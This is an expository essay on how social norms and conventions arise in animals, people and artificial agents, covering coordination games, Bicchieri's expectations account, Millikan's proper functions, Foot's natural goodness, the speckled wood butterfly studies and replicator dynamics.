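# Natural norms and deliberately selected conventions: how social norms arise in natural and artificial agents

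## Regularities, conventions and social norms

A social norm is a regularity in a group that persists because of how members react when someone conforms to it or breaks it. Examples include queuing, table manners and the size of a restaurant tip. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied norms. Biologists now look for them in other animals, and computer scientists in artificial agents, meaning programs that act in an environment or deal with one another. Much of this work is about how norms arise. Some standards of behaviour exist because selection shaped the agents that follow them, where selection means any process in which variants that do better by some measure become more common. Others exist because agents compared the alternatives and adopted one, and many have some other origin.

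This section begins with three cases. In a dry landscape, all the animals in an area drink at the same water source. In any one country, motorists drive on the same side of the road. In a group that shares food, members scold, shun or strike anyone who takes too much.

Some shared patterns of behaviour are mere regularities. Animals may gather at the only waterhole in an area simply because each one needs to drink. As Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues point out in *In search of animal normativity*, an animal unaware of any others of its species would still go there. Similarly, Westra and Andrews note in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that people tend to open doors with the right hand because most people are right-handed, and nobody objects to a person who uses the left.

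A convention is a regularity that members of a group follow largely because the others do, even though a different one would have worked about as well. For example, a driver keeps right in France because other drivers there do, and the same driver will keep left in Britain.

Restraint over shared food is different because a member who takes too much benefits unless the others react. Their reactions make restraint worthwhile, so the pattern is a social norm. Other animals may have such norms too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) gives the example of the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish but prefers their mucus. Males chase away females that eat the mucus.

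### Two games

With game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, we can state the difference between the motorists and the diners more exactly. An equilibrium is a combination of behaviours in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road. Each can keep to her own left or right. Passing safely is worth 1 to each driver, and a collision is worth 0. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

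| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. So is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin. Neither can do better by changing alone, but they collide half the time, so each has an expected payoff of only ½. A coordination game is an interaction with several equilibria in which agents do best by matching one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the same payoffs for two people who want to dine together and must choose between two restaurants. The payoffs don't favour either side of the road, so each driver needs a belief about what other drivers will do, usually based on precedent. The philosopher David Lewis based his influential 1969 definition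 of convention on problems of this kind.

People can solve some of these problems without a convention. Pedestrians who meet head-on, for example, often work it out on the spot, as Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone observe in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*. They suggest that strong norms form only where improvising each time would be too slow or too costly. In an experiment they review, pairs of players steered markers towards two targets, one worth more than the other, and neither player earned anything if both went to the same one. When players could watch each other and change course, they adjusted as they went if the prizes were 1 and 2 cents, but developed stable arrangements, such as taking turns, if the larger prize was 4 cents.

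The shared food example has a different structure. Two people draw on one store, and each can take a fair share or grab more. The numbers here show how each outcome ranks for each person, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| | B takes a fair share | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes a fair share** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A grabs** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by grabbing, whatever B does. By grabbing, A gets 3 instead of 2 if B takes a fair share, and 1 instead of 0 if B grabs. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to grab, although both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately and are each tempted to confess at the other's expense.

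In the driving game, a driver who learns that the other will keep right has enough reason to do the same, but in the prisoner's dilemma, learning that the other person will hold back only strengthens the temptation to grab. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes how a norm of cooperation changes this. Once people expect sanctions for grabbing, they most prefer that both hold back, and next that both grab. Grabbing from someone who holds back falls to third, and holding back alone is still the worst. Each person now does best by matching the other, so the dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which everyone follows the norm and one in which nobody does.

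Bicchieri also distinguishes conventions from social norms by who is harmed when someone breaks them. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks foolish, but the others lose almost nothing and have little reason to punish her. Someone who grabs more than her share leaves less for everyone else. But a convention can also be a social norm. Driving on the wrong side of the road endangers other people, and Hawkins and colleagues note that people condemn it as reckless.

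### Two accounts of a social norm

Conforming to a social norm often means giving something up. On Bicchieri's account, a person does so when she believes that enough people in the relevant group follow the norm (an empirical expectation), and that enough of them think she ought to follow it and may punish her if she does not (a normative expectation). The person's preference for conforming is conditional on these beliefs, so if they change, her behaviour will too. A convention requires only the empirical expectation. For example, to adopt a sign language I need only believe that the people around me use it.

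One strength of this account is that it explains how a norm can persist after it becomes unpopular. Most members of a group may privately dislike a norm but assume that the others approve, because they see only obedience, a situation psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri argues that telling people what their neighbours think may not end the norm, because they must also trust that the others will change their behaviour and that nobody will punish the first to stop. One of her examples is honour killing, where relatives may act mainly because the community would ridicule and ostracise them if they refused. She distinguishes social norms from moral norms, to which people's allegiance is unconditional, so that other people's behaviour might excuse someone for not paying dues but not for committing an atrocity.

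Westra and Andrews start from behavior instead. They define a "normative regularity" as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community", and leave open what mental states are involved. A pattern is socially maintained when other members' reactions explain why individuals conform. These reactions can be negative (a blow, gossip, a refusal to cooperate) or positive (praise, inclusion, teaching). Jumping a queue draws such reactions, unlike opening a door with the left hand.

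Westra and Andrews leave psychology out of their definition because researchers disagree about the psychology of norms. Some theorists require explicit rules, others a special motive to comply or a distinctive feeling, and each requirement yields a different list of the creatures that have norms. Westra and Andrews would rather find the socially maintained patterns first and then investigate what produces them. They expect the causes to vary between norms and between people.

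Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, object more directly that Bicchieri's account requires people to hold beliefs about other people's beliefs. Most developmental psychologists date this ability to about four and a half years of age, and researchers disagree about how much even adults use it in daily life. The account therefore risks making ordinary conformity more intellectual than it is. Bicchieri grants that people mostly follow norms as default rules, without reflection, and she offers her cost-benefit model of compliance as a rational reconstruction of their conduct. She could probably treat the expectations in her account the same way, which would partly answer the objection.

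The definition by social maintenance also covers some awkward cases. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat swarm-mates that fall out of line. These reactions help to maintain a pattern of conformity, so the pattern meets the definition. Andrews and colleagues accept this result and say that the breadth is intentional, since a narrow definition at the outset could exclude mechanisms that later turn out to matter. Counting a cricket's appetite as enforcement may seem to leave something out. Still, an observer can record how crickets, children or computer programs react to a deviant without first settling what any of them believes, which is a considerable advantage when comparing such different agents. The expectations Bicchieri describes are more useful to someone who wants to persuade a village to give up a harmful custom.

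### Natural norms and deliberately selected conventions

Neither account depends on how a norm began. A natural norm, by contrast, is a standard for behaviour characteristic of a kind of agent, defined by the history of selection that explains why the behaviour exists (philosophers speak here of the behaviour's proper function). A deliberately selected convention, such as the metric system, is one that agents adopted because they represented the alternatives and settled on one, by agreement, vote, stipulation or law. Unchosen conventions fall between the two. Groups reach them through selection, learning or precedent, without anyone comparing the alternatives on the group's behalf.

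The contrast between nature and convention is ancient. Aristotle wrote that money exists "not by nature but by law" and that people have the power to change it and make it useless. He also held that no name belongs naturally to its object. But his word for law, *nomos*, also covers custom, and a custom can arise without a legislator. In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything, and he thought that languages and money had developed in the same way, gradually and without explicit agreement. He is almost certainly right about how language began, since, as Bertrand Russell later remarked, people who could not yet speak could not have met to agree on what to call things.

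On Hume's account, we can call something conventional without knowing how it arose. The distinction between natural norms and deliberately selected conventions combines three questions: where a regularity came from, whether it could have been otherwise, and what keeps it in place. The examples below show that the answer to the first doesn't settle the other two. A regularity can arise through selection, without anyone choosing it, and still have had alternatives or need enforcement. People can also choose a convention for good reason, or one that persists without enforcement.

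| Regularity | Where did it come from? | Could it have been otherwise? | What keeps it in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals drink at one water source | Thirst and the lie of the land | No, if there is only one source | The same thirst |
| Motorists keep to one side | Precedent, in some places law | Yes, either side works | Fear of collision, blame, fines |
| Cleaner wrasse spare their clients' mucus | Presumably natural selection | Probably not, since biting harms any client | Chases by partners, punishment by clients |
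| People measure in metres | Stipulation and law | Yes, other units would do | The need to match other people's measurements |
| Trading firms race for speed | Competition | No, under the same market rules | Losses to faster rivals |
| Pricing algorithms hold prices high | Trial-and-error learning | Yes, prices differ between runs | Price wars against undercutting |

The last two rows come from *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026). High-frequency trading firms profit by reacting to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The pressure to get faster is social, since a firm without competitors would have no reason to spend the money. But no market with these rules settles on slower trading, because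 the first firm to invest in speed would gain an advantage and the others have no way to punish it. The race is therefore not a convention, since it has only one stable outcome.

In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms that learn from reward repeatedly set prices in competition with one another. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices, so no single price was inevitable. Nobody picked any of those prices for the group, which makes the outcome look like an unchosen convention with a penalty for cutting prices.

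Whether a regularity could have been otherwise is often a matter of degree. Anagnou and Salge give the example of sharecropping, in which a labourer pays the landowner with part of the crop. The arrangement spreads the risk of a failed harvest, which helps to explain why it is common, but that risk does not determine how the crop is divided. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones. The environment had narrowed the options, and local custom determined which of the remaining ones each village used. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measures the arbitrariness of an outcome by how likely it was to emerge, and concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional".

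Norms can also have mixed origins. Westra and Andrews suggest that norms about infant care probably draw on mechanisms that evolved because they helped relatives survive. New parents in industrialised countries also buy books on infant care.

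## Natural norms: standards set by a history of selection

A doctor may call a heart defective because it pumps weakly, although nobody made rules for hearts. People judge animal behaviour similarly. Beavers slap their tails on the water when they notice danger, and the rest of the colony takes cover. A beaver that watches a wolf approach and does nothing seems to have failed. But beavers never agreed on a rule to warn each other, so it is unclear what could have set the standard.

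Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, trace the modern debate to a challenge from Robert Cummins, who asked how there could be something an object ought to do if nobody had designed it for a purpose. In his own account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to a larger system that interests investigators, so a part that contributes nothing has no function and cannot malfunction.

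### Millikan's proper functions

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of mind and language, answered this challenge in 1984 by looking to the past. Her account has four steps:

1. An animal's ancestors had a certain trait, which may be an organ or a way of behaving.
2. In those ancestors, the trait had a certain effect.
3. The effect helped the ancestors to survive and reproduce, and they passed the trait on.
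4. The animal has the trait partly because of this history, so producing the effect is what the trait is for. Millikan calls this its proper function.

A heart has the proper function of pumping blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped their owners leave descendants. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because it doesn't explain why anyone has a heart. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because of its ancestry, so past selection can set a standard that a present individual fails to meet.

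The standard is set by the past successes that explain why a trait exists today, not by the average outcome. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is what sperm are for, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are sperm today.

Selection also involves competition, which the four steps leave implicit. Christie, Brusse and colleagues make it explicit in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* In their restatement of the theory, the ancestral population must have varied, and the effect must have given some individuals more offspring than they would have had with an alternative trait available at the time. The trait's frequency today must be partly due to that advantage.

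The beaver's tail slap, an example that Ryder and colleagues use, fits this pattern. Ancestral beavers slapped the water at signs of danger, the beavers that heard them fled, and both habits spread because they kept beavers alive. The proper function of a slap is therefore to get the hearers out of danger. It can go unfulfilled in several ways:

- A beaver with nerve damage in its tail sees a wolf and cannot slap. This is a malfunction.
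- A healthy beaver slaps, but the colony is too far away to hear. Nothing is wrong with the beaver. The conditions in which its ancestors' slaps worked, which Millikan calls Normal conditions (with a capital N), are missing.
- A beaver slaps at a floating log. The hearers flee from nothing, and on Millikan's theory the slap has misrepresented the situation, since slaps did their job in the past only when there was danger.

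Something new can also have a proper function. A chameleon may display a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, which derives from the function of the colour-changing mechanism. Millikan's definition doesn't mention genes, so it covers anything that exists as a copy of earlier things because of what those things did. Millikan's *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* treats conventions as copied patterns too. Whether the training of an AI system counts as this kind of selection is a separate question.

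### Thompson and Foot on the life of the species

The philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot also hold that living things can be defective by a natural standard, but they derive the standard from how a species lives. Thompson discussed sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying", which is true even if most mayflies die before they can breed. The sentence describes a form of life that an individual mayfly can fail to meet.

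In her 2001 book *Natural Goodness*, Foot added that these descriptions set standards only when they concern something that matters to how members of the species survive and reproduce. A peacock without a bright tail is defective, because peacocks attract mates with their tails. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head is merely unusual, if the patch plays no part in the bird's life. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is also defective. Foot judged people in the same way. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so a person who breaks them lightly has a defect as a human being.

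Foot distinguished a feature's function from its evolutionary history. She used "function" to mean the part a feature plays in the lives of a species' present members, whereas calling it an adaptation is a claim about the species' past.

The two approaches usually agree, but they can diverge when circumstances change. A colony of beavers might live for a few generations on an island without predators. On Millikan's account, the slap is still for escaping danger, and a beaver that cannot slap still has a malfunction. On Foot's account, slapping is no longer part of how these beavers live, so the inability seems harmless, though she could answer that the relevant form of life belongs to beavers everywhere. If the slaps also happened to break thin ice at the entrance to the lodge, and the colony came to depend on this, a beaver that could not slap would immediately be defective in this respect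 on Foot's account. It would not be so on Millikan's account until breaking ice had helped to explain why the beavers still slap.

### The argument that natural norms are norms

The case for treating Millikan's functions as norms can be set out in four premises:

1. Many traits exist because of an effect that they had in ancestors.
2. That history settles which effect the trait is for.
3. An individual can have such a trait and fail to produce the effect.
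4. A standard that an individual can fail to meet is a norm.

It follows that many traits, including many kinds of behaviour, come with norms. Critics have attacked every one of the premises.

### Selection with feedback

Christie and colleagues argue that a trait's effect explains the trait only in unusually simple cases, where the environment stays the same while the trait spreads. The spread of a trait often changes how useful it is.

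Their main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, which has red-headed and black-headed forms. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed birds out of nest holes. But they also fight each other, which leaves them less time and energy for their chicks. In the wild there are about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one.

Biologists explain such mixtures with the Hawk-Dove game. Hawks fight for a resource and Doves give way. The resource has value V and a fight does harm C, where C is larger than V. The cells show the average payoff to the animal on the left.

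| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk gets p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a Dove gets (1 − p)V/2. These are equal when p = V/C. Below this share, Hawks do better than Doves and increase, and above it they do worse and decline. If the finches fitted this simple game exactly, a population with one-quarter red-heads would mean that losing a fight harms a bird four times as much as gaining a nest hole benefits it.

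According to the selection theory, the function of red-headed birds' aggression is to win nest holes. Christie and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds are aggressive, or why both forms survive. In one model of the species, a population of only red-heads would collapse. The interaction between the two forms explains these facts, and a statement of function leaves that interaction out.

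They find a similar gap with some annual plants, whose seeds sprout in different years. This wastes opportunities in good years but saves the lineage in a drought, so an explanation must count the years when the trait does badly as well as the years when it does well. Signals such as the tail slap are especially hard for the theory to handle because the value of each habit depends on the other. Slapping helps only if other beavers flee, and fleeing at a slap helps only if slaps coincide with danger.

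Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function is only one part of an evolutionary explanation, even in simple cases. For him, whether a trait has a function depends on whether the population has reached a stable equilibrium. Once it has, selection would soon eliminate the red-heads' aggression if it stopped winning them nest holes, so it makes sense to say what the aggression is for. A population's use of signals can also reach a stable equilibrium. In the simplest model, with two equally likely situations, two signals and two responses, the population always evolves fully informative signals. With three or more situations, it sometimes gets stuck with signals that are only partly informative.

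Christie and colleagues anticipate this reply and think it makes functions too easy to attribute. Doctors with stethoscopes have saved many lives by listening to hearts, so the thumping noise helps explain why people with hearts are alive. But their own restatement of the theory suggests that this does not make the noise a function of the heart. A function requires an advantage over some available alternative, and people with thumping hearts never competed with people whose hearts were silent.

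Still, a trait's evolution depends on many things besides its helpful effects, and *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection* asks why the theory should single those effects out. Its most promising answer is that they help to explain what signals and mental states represent. Shea (2024) defends such a view in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*. To know what a signal is about, we need to know the conditions in which responding to it led to success, but we don't need a full account of how common the signal became.

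Okasha concedes that the theory has a problem with one kind of case. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males beat blue, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange, as in rock, paper, scissors. The three forms rise and fall in a cycle, and at any moment most males are using a strategy that selection is making rarer. The theory still gives every strategy a function because each was once an advantage, which Okasha thinks is the wrong result. Nobody knows how common such cycles are, but where they occur, a natural norm has a weak basis.

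### Which effect counts

A single history can support several descriptions of what a trait is for. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, imagines mice whose main predator is a hawk that makes a distinctive sound. Over many generations, the mice's hearing becomes tuned to the frequency of that sound. Then a mutation produces hawks that are almost silent at that frequency, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. The mouse's hearing has failed if it is for detecting hawks, but not if it is for detecting that sound, and under both descriptions the same mice survived for the same reasons.

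Millikan can say that nothing in the mouse is broken, because the conditions in which its ancestors' ears worked no longer hold. That would settle whether this is a malfunction, but not which task the mouse's hearing has.

Winning looks for the standard in the organism's own machinery. A cell's proteins have to fold into the right shape to work, and sensor molecules react when too many have misfolded. The cell may then make more of the molecules that help with folding, slow protein production or, in bad cases, destroy itself. Because the sensors respond only to some differences between molecules, the cell sorts success from failure at a fixed level of detail, which doesn't depend on how a biologist would describe it. Winning calls this the organism's "perspective", though he doesn't mean that cells think. This kind of standard doesn't depend on history, so an animal that came into existence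 by accident this morning would already have it.

The account is more convincing for cells than for whole organs or behaviour. No single part of the body checks whether the heart is pumping well enough. Winning suggests that many small checks inside cells add up to a standard for the heart, but he acknowledges that biologists cannot yet trace how they do so.

The checks can also go wrong. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the healthy cells that make insulin. If the body's own corrections set the standard, those cells would seem to be at fault. Winning could point to other processes in the body that respond to the damage, but he would then need a way to decide which of them sets the standard. One way is to look at the history of selection. Immune systems persisted because they fought infection, and destroying insulin-producing cells played no part in that.

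### Defective traits

Paul Sheldon Davies, a philosopher of biology, argues that a history of selection cannot explain malfunction. Selection favoured tails that could slap. If the theory assigns the function of slapping only to tails of that successful type, a tail that cannot slap falls outside the type, and the standard doesn't apply to it. If the theory assigns the function to tails of every type, it includes even variants that selection eliminated. Either way, the theory gives no good grounds for saying that a tail has the function but cannot perform it.

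The objection is weakest for damage that happens during life. A tail that worked until an accident began as a member of the successful type, and Davies needs a further argument to show that it leaves the type when it stops working. A beaver born unable to slap its tail is a harder case for the theory. A defender can say that a tail belongs to the type if it descends from tails that worked and grew by roughly the same process, even if one step of that process failed. Doctors reason in much the same way about a baby born with a hole between the chambers of the heart. They still count the organ as a heart, but a defective one.

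"Roughly the same process" is vague, and some growths will be so deformed that no one can say whether they are tails. But most biological categories have unclear edges, and clear cases of malfunction remain. Davies raises a more basic objection by asking why past success should impose any standard on descendants.

### Standards without an authority

The philosopher Martin Kusch raises a similar doubt. He thinks a real norm needs an authority who introduced it and who punishes departures from it. Nobody introduced a norm for hearts, so he considers talk of biological norms only a metaphor. Pelland (2019), in *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, replies that authorities themselves need norms to judge what counts as a departure. Either those norms must come from a further authority, which leads to an infinite regress, or they can come from something else, in which case not every norm needs an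 authority. He gives the standard use of "LOL" as an example of a norm that nobody decreed.

Pelland's regress shows that some norms must have another source, but it doesn't show that the source is selection. Millikan's position is more modest. In a passage Pelland quotes, she notes that philosophers usually use "normative" for what prescribes or evaluates, and says that there are other norms. Even an average is a norm in the sense that individual cases can depart from it. She counts biological norms among these non-evaluative norms. Shea, who relies on selected functions in his theory, likewise says that the correctness of a biological signal is "not genuinely normative", because it doesn't prescribe what anyone ought to do.

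On this reading, the argument from the four premises succeeds, at least for traits in populations that have stabilized. But its conclusion is limited, because it lets us say that a beaver's warning system has failed but gives us no grounds for saying that the beaver did wrong.

### From a natural norm to a social norm

Suppose a healthy beaver never slaps its tail, and the rest of the colony treats it as before. Its relatives may be more likely to die, and over many generations failure to slap may become rarer. The slap then has a proper function but no social maintenance, so it isn't a social norm.

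Winning discusses a theory by the philosopher John Haugeland, who imagined a community of creatures that imitate one another, encourage conformity and discourage deviance, perhaps with smiles and electric shocks. The creatures need no beliefs about rules, and the standards they enforce need not benefit anyone. But they must all sort behaviour in the same way. For example, chess players who had never written down the rules could enforce them only if they all responded to the same piece as the king. Imitation alone would not be enough, because one act can be copied in many different ways.

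A pattern can be both a natural norm and a social one. One example may be the restraint of female cleaner wrasse, which males help to maintain by chasing them. If selection favoured both the restraint and the chasing, each also has a proper function. Driving on the right in France is a social norm but is not characteristic of any kind of animal.

### Infanticide and reasons to comply

When new males take over a group of lions or Hanuman langurs (a South Asian monkey), they often kill the unweaned young. In the 1970s, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy proposed an explanation for langurs. A mother rarely conceives while nursing, so a male that kills an earlier male's infant can father his own sooner. If this is right, the killing meets all four of Millikan's conditions. Its proper function is to make the mothers fertile again, and a male that leaves the infants alone falls short of a natural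 norm.

The killing of cubs by incoming male lions isn't a social norm. Lionesses defend their cubs, sometimes together, and the killing persists despite their reactions. Their defence presumably also has a proper function, which is to prevent what the male's attack is for. Natural norms can therefore conflict within a single group, because each derives from what helped particular ancestors to reproduce.

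The male that spares the infants has a reason to kill them only if an agent has a reason to do whatever its traits are for, and this case makes that principle very hard to believe. The human craving for sugar, which Okasha mentions, also counts against it. The craving was useful to our ancestors and is often harmful now. A person who turns down a slice of cake makes no mistake, even though doing so frustrates what the craving is for.

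Pelland suggests that expectation may link biological rules to explicit ones. Human infants and animals look longer at events that seem impossible, and he thinks the same sense that something is not as it should be may underlie our feeling that someone has broken a rule. This might explain how rules come to feel binding, but it doesn't give a reason to obey them. A zoologist could be astonished that a new male ignored the infants in his group, yet not think that he ought to have killed them.

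According to subjectivist theories, an agent's reasons depend on her own desires or other attitudes. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, holds that a scientific approach to philosophy favours these theories. If they are right, a natural norm gives nobody a reason by itself. A heart patient has a reason to take her medicine because she wants to live, and she can use the selection history of hearts at most to work out what the medicine needs to achieve.

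Foot rejects this view of reasons. She thinks people have reason to keep promises and care for children whether or not they want to, because human beings cannot live well otherwise. Unlike Millikan's account, hers therefore offers a way to get from a natural standard to a reason. But infanticide is a problem for her as well. "The incoming male langur kills the infants" sounds like a true description of how langurs live, and the killing helps the male reproduce, so a male that refrains would seem defective. She could accept this and deny that anything similar follows for people, who can question their impulses and whose children depend on long and reliable care.

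Suppose selection had favoured men who harmed their stepchildren. On Millikan's theory the harm would have a proper function, but Foot could still call it a defect, which seems a better verdict. But people have also fought wars throughout their history, and Foot has to explain why keeping promises belongs to the human form of life in the relevant sense and war does not. It is hard to see how she could do so without first judging which of the two is good.

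## Conventions that arise without anyone choosing them

Natural selection can produce conventions (rules that had equally good alternatives), though people often contrast evolved and conventional behaviour. The Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to explain the two forms of Gouldian finch, shows how this can happen.

### Owners and intruders

Suppose a resource is worth 2 points and an animal that loses a fight loses 4 points. Two Hawks that meet get (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 and the Dove gets 0, while two Doves get 1 each on average. If animals can only be Hawks or Doves, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, and every animal averages 0.5.

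In many disputes, one of the animals got there first. Suppose the animals can tell which of them is the owner, and each is the owner half the time. They could then follow the rule "fight if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder". Four strategies are possible for an animal that reacts only to its role, and they do as follows against an opponent that follows the ownership rule:

- **The ownership rule** earns 1. The animal gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, and nobody fights.
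- **Hawk** earns 0.5. It takes 2 from an intruder, who yields, but gets −1 from fighting an owner.
- **Dove** earns 0.5. It shares with an intruder and gets 1, but gets 0 from an owner.
- **The reverse rule**, "yield if you are the owner, fight if you are the intruder", earns 0. As owner, the animal shares with an intruder who also yields, and gets 1. As intruder, it attacks an owner who fights back, and gets −1.

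In a population that follows the ownership rule, any rare mutant with a different strategy therefore does worse than the residents. Biologists call such a rule an evolutionarily stable strategy. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) defines this as a strategy that no rare mutant can outperform. If a mutant does as well as the residents, the residents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. The ownership rule doesn't need this second condition, because every rare mutant does worse than the residents.

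The same is true of the reverse rule, because nothing in the calculation depends on what "owner" means. Swapping the two roles throughout gives the same numbers. The reverse rule earns 1 against itself, while against it Hawk and Dove each earn 0.5 and the ownership rule earns 0.

| | Meets the ownership rule | Meets the reverse rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership rule** | 1 | 0 |
| **Reverse rule** | 0 | 1 |

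These are the payoffs of the driving game. If selection established the ownership rule in some species, the rule would be a natural norm, because its effects explain why it spread. It would also be an unchosen convention, because the opposite rule would have worked equally well.

But biologists almost never find the reverse rule in nature. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that the simple game can explain this only if we add a real difference between owners and intruders, such as how much each values the property. The game also treats every meeting as separate. Under the reverse rule, an animal that wins a territory becomes its owner and must give it up to the next arrival, so winning is worth much less than the game assumes.

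Animals or people might also learn such a rule instead of inheriting it, as people learn what a "private property" sign means. De Beule (2012), in *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game*, simulated agents that receive a signal, "first" or "second", and keep a score for each action they could take in response. They choose each action with probability proportional to its score. Each payoff raises the score of the action that produced it, and older payoffs count for less over time. The best action for one agent depends on what the others have learned, so small shared preferences grow. A fixed group of learners did not always agree on a rule, because some became set in different habits. When new learners kept replacing old ones, and the agents did not learn too quickly, the group came to share either the ownership rule or its reverse.

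### The speckled wood butterfly

In the summer of 1976, the zoologist Nick Davies seemed to find the ownership rule at work in a wood near Oxford. Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. If another male flies down from the treetops, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds and the intruder leaves. Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, interviewed Davies about his experiments, which had four parts:

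1. Davies removed the owner of a patch. Each time, a male from the treetops settled there and defended it, which suggested that the spiral flights had been keeping other males out.
2. He kept the owner in a net until a newcomer had settled, then released him. The newcomer won every contest, even if he had held the patch for only a minute or two and the old owner had held it for hours.
3. To check that the net had not weakened the males, he released some owners onto empty patches. They quickly took them up again.
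4. He slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the first one noticing, which he remembers managing only five times. When the two met, they fought hard.

The results fit the ownership rule very well. The current owner won, and when both males had reason to behave as owners, neither backed down. Davies published the study in 1978, and theorists cited it as an example of animals settling disputes by an arbitrary cue.

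Later research has mostly gone against this reading. Leimar and McNamara describe field observations in which a male who left his patch for a while usually won it back from the newcomer in an aerial contest. In a large outdoor cage, males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the territory. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations of the species and concluded that ownership is not an arbitrary cue for these butterflies. They also ruled out the suggestion that the old owner lost to a warmer rival because he had cooled down in the net. In their view, aggressive males are more likely to become owners, and each win makes a male more likely to win again.

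Davies had marked the males with coloured spots and regrets not checking whether the colours affected the contests, as they may have done. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* discusses a later experiment in which males with a red spot were more likely to win than males with a green one. The paper suggests that red-spotted males looked less attractive to their rivals, who gave up chasing them sooner.

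Davies now says that he adopted the theorists' interpretation too quickly. He thinks that owners usually win because they differ from intruders in some real way, such as fighting ability, and that his butterflies gave up early because another patch would soon become vacant. Most of the males in his wood eventually got a patch. But holding one does matter. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) put males in an enclosure with a single sunny patch, and the resident males mated about twice as often as the others.

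Birds also seem to respond to more than who arrived first. Davies describes an experiment in which John Krebs removed great tits from their territories and found that the longer an intruder had been in place, the harder he was to evict. A bird that knows a territory well has more to lose, which would explain the result without any convention.

The best-known example of an arbitrary ownership rule in animals has therefore failed, and Kemp and Wiklund suspect there may be none in the wild. The game still shows that selection could produce one. Learned birdsong is a more promising example of an animal convention. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, the economist and philosopher Ken Binmore (2008) notes that the young of some species learn complicated songs from experienced birds, and that the songs help determine who mates with whom. He thinks the birds coordinate through culture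 without knowing anything about the arrangement.

### How a small lead becomes a convention

The driving game shows how one of two equally good behaviours can take over a population. Let x be the share of drivers who keep left. If drivers meet at random, a driver who keeps left passes safely with probability x, so the average payoff from keeping left is x. The average payoff from keeping right is 1 − x. The average payoff over all drivers is x² + (1 − x)², because a share x of them get x and the rest get 1 − x.

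The replicator equation is a standard model of selection. It assumes that the share of a behaviour grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. If x′ is the rate at which x changes,

x′ = x[x − x² − (1 − x)²].

Since x − x² is the same as x(1 − x), we can take a factor of (1 − x) out of the bracket. What remains is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, so

**x′ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).**

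As long as some drivers keep left and others keep right, the first two factors are positive, so the sign of 2x − 1 determines the direction of change. The share of drivers keeping left rises to one if it starts above half and falls to zero if it starts below half. At x = 0.6 it rises at a rate of 0.048, and at x = 0.4 it falls at the same rate. The population can also stay at exactly one half, but any imbalance will grow. A population that starts with 51% of drivers on the left ends up entirely on the left, although the left is no better than the right.

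The equation doesn't specify why successful behaviour spreads. Careful drivers might survive longer, or people might imitate those who have fewer accidents. The equation also applies to animals that follow either the ownership rule or its reverse, because the payoffs are the same.

A worse convention can win in this way too. Suppose two drivers who both keep right get 2 instead of 1, perhaps because their cars suit that side. Keeping right then earns 2(1 − x), and the equation becomes x′ = x(1 − x)(3x − 2). If more than two-thirds of drivers keep left at the start, everyone ends up on the worse side, and no driver can do better by switching alone.

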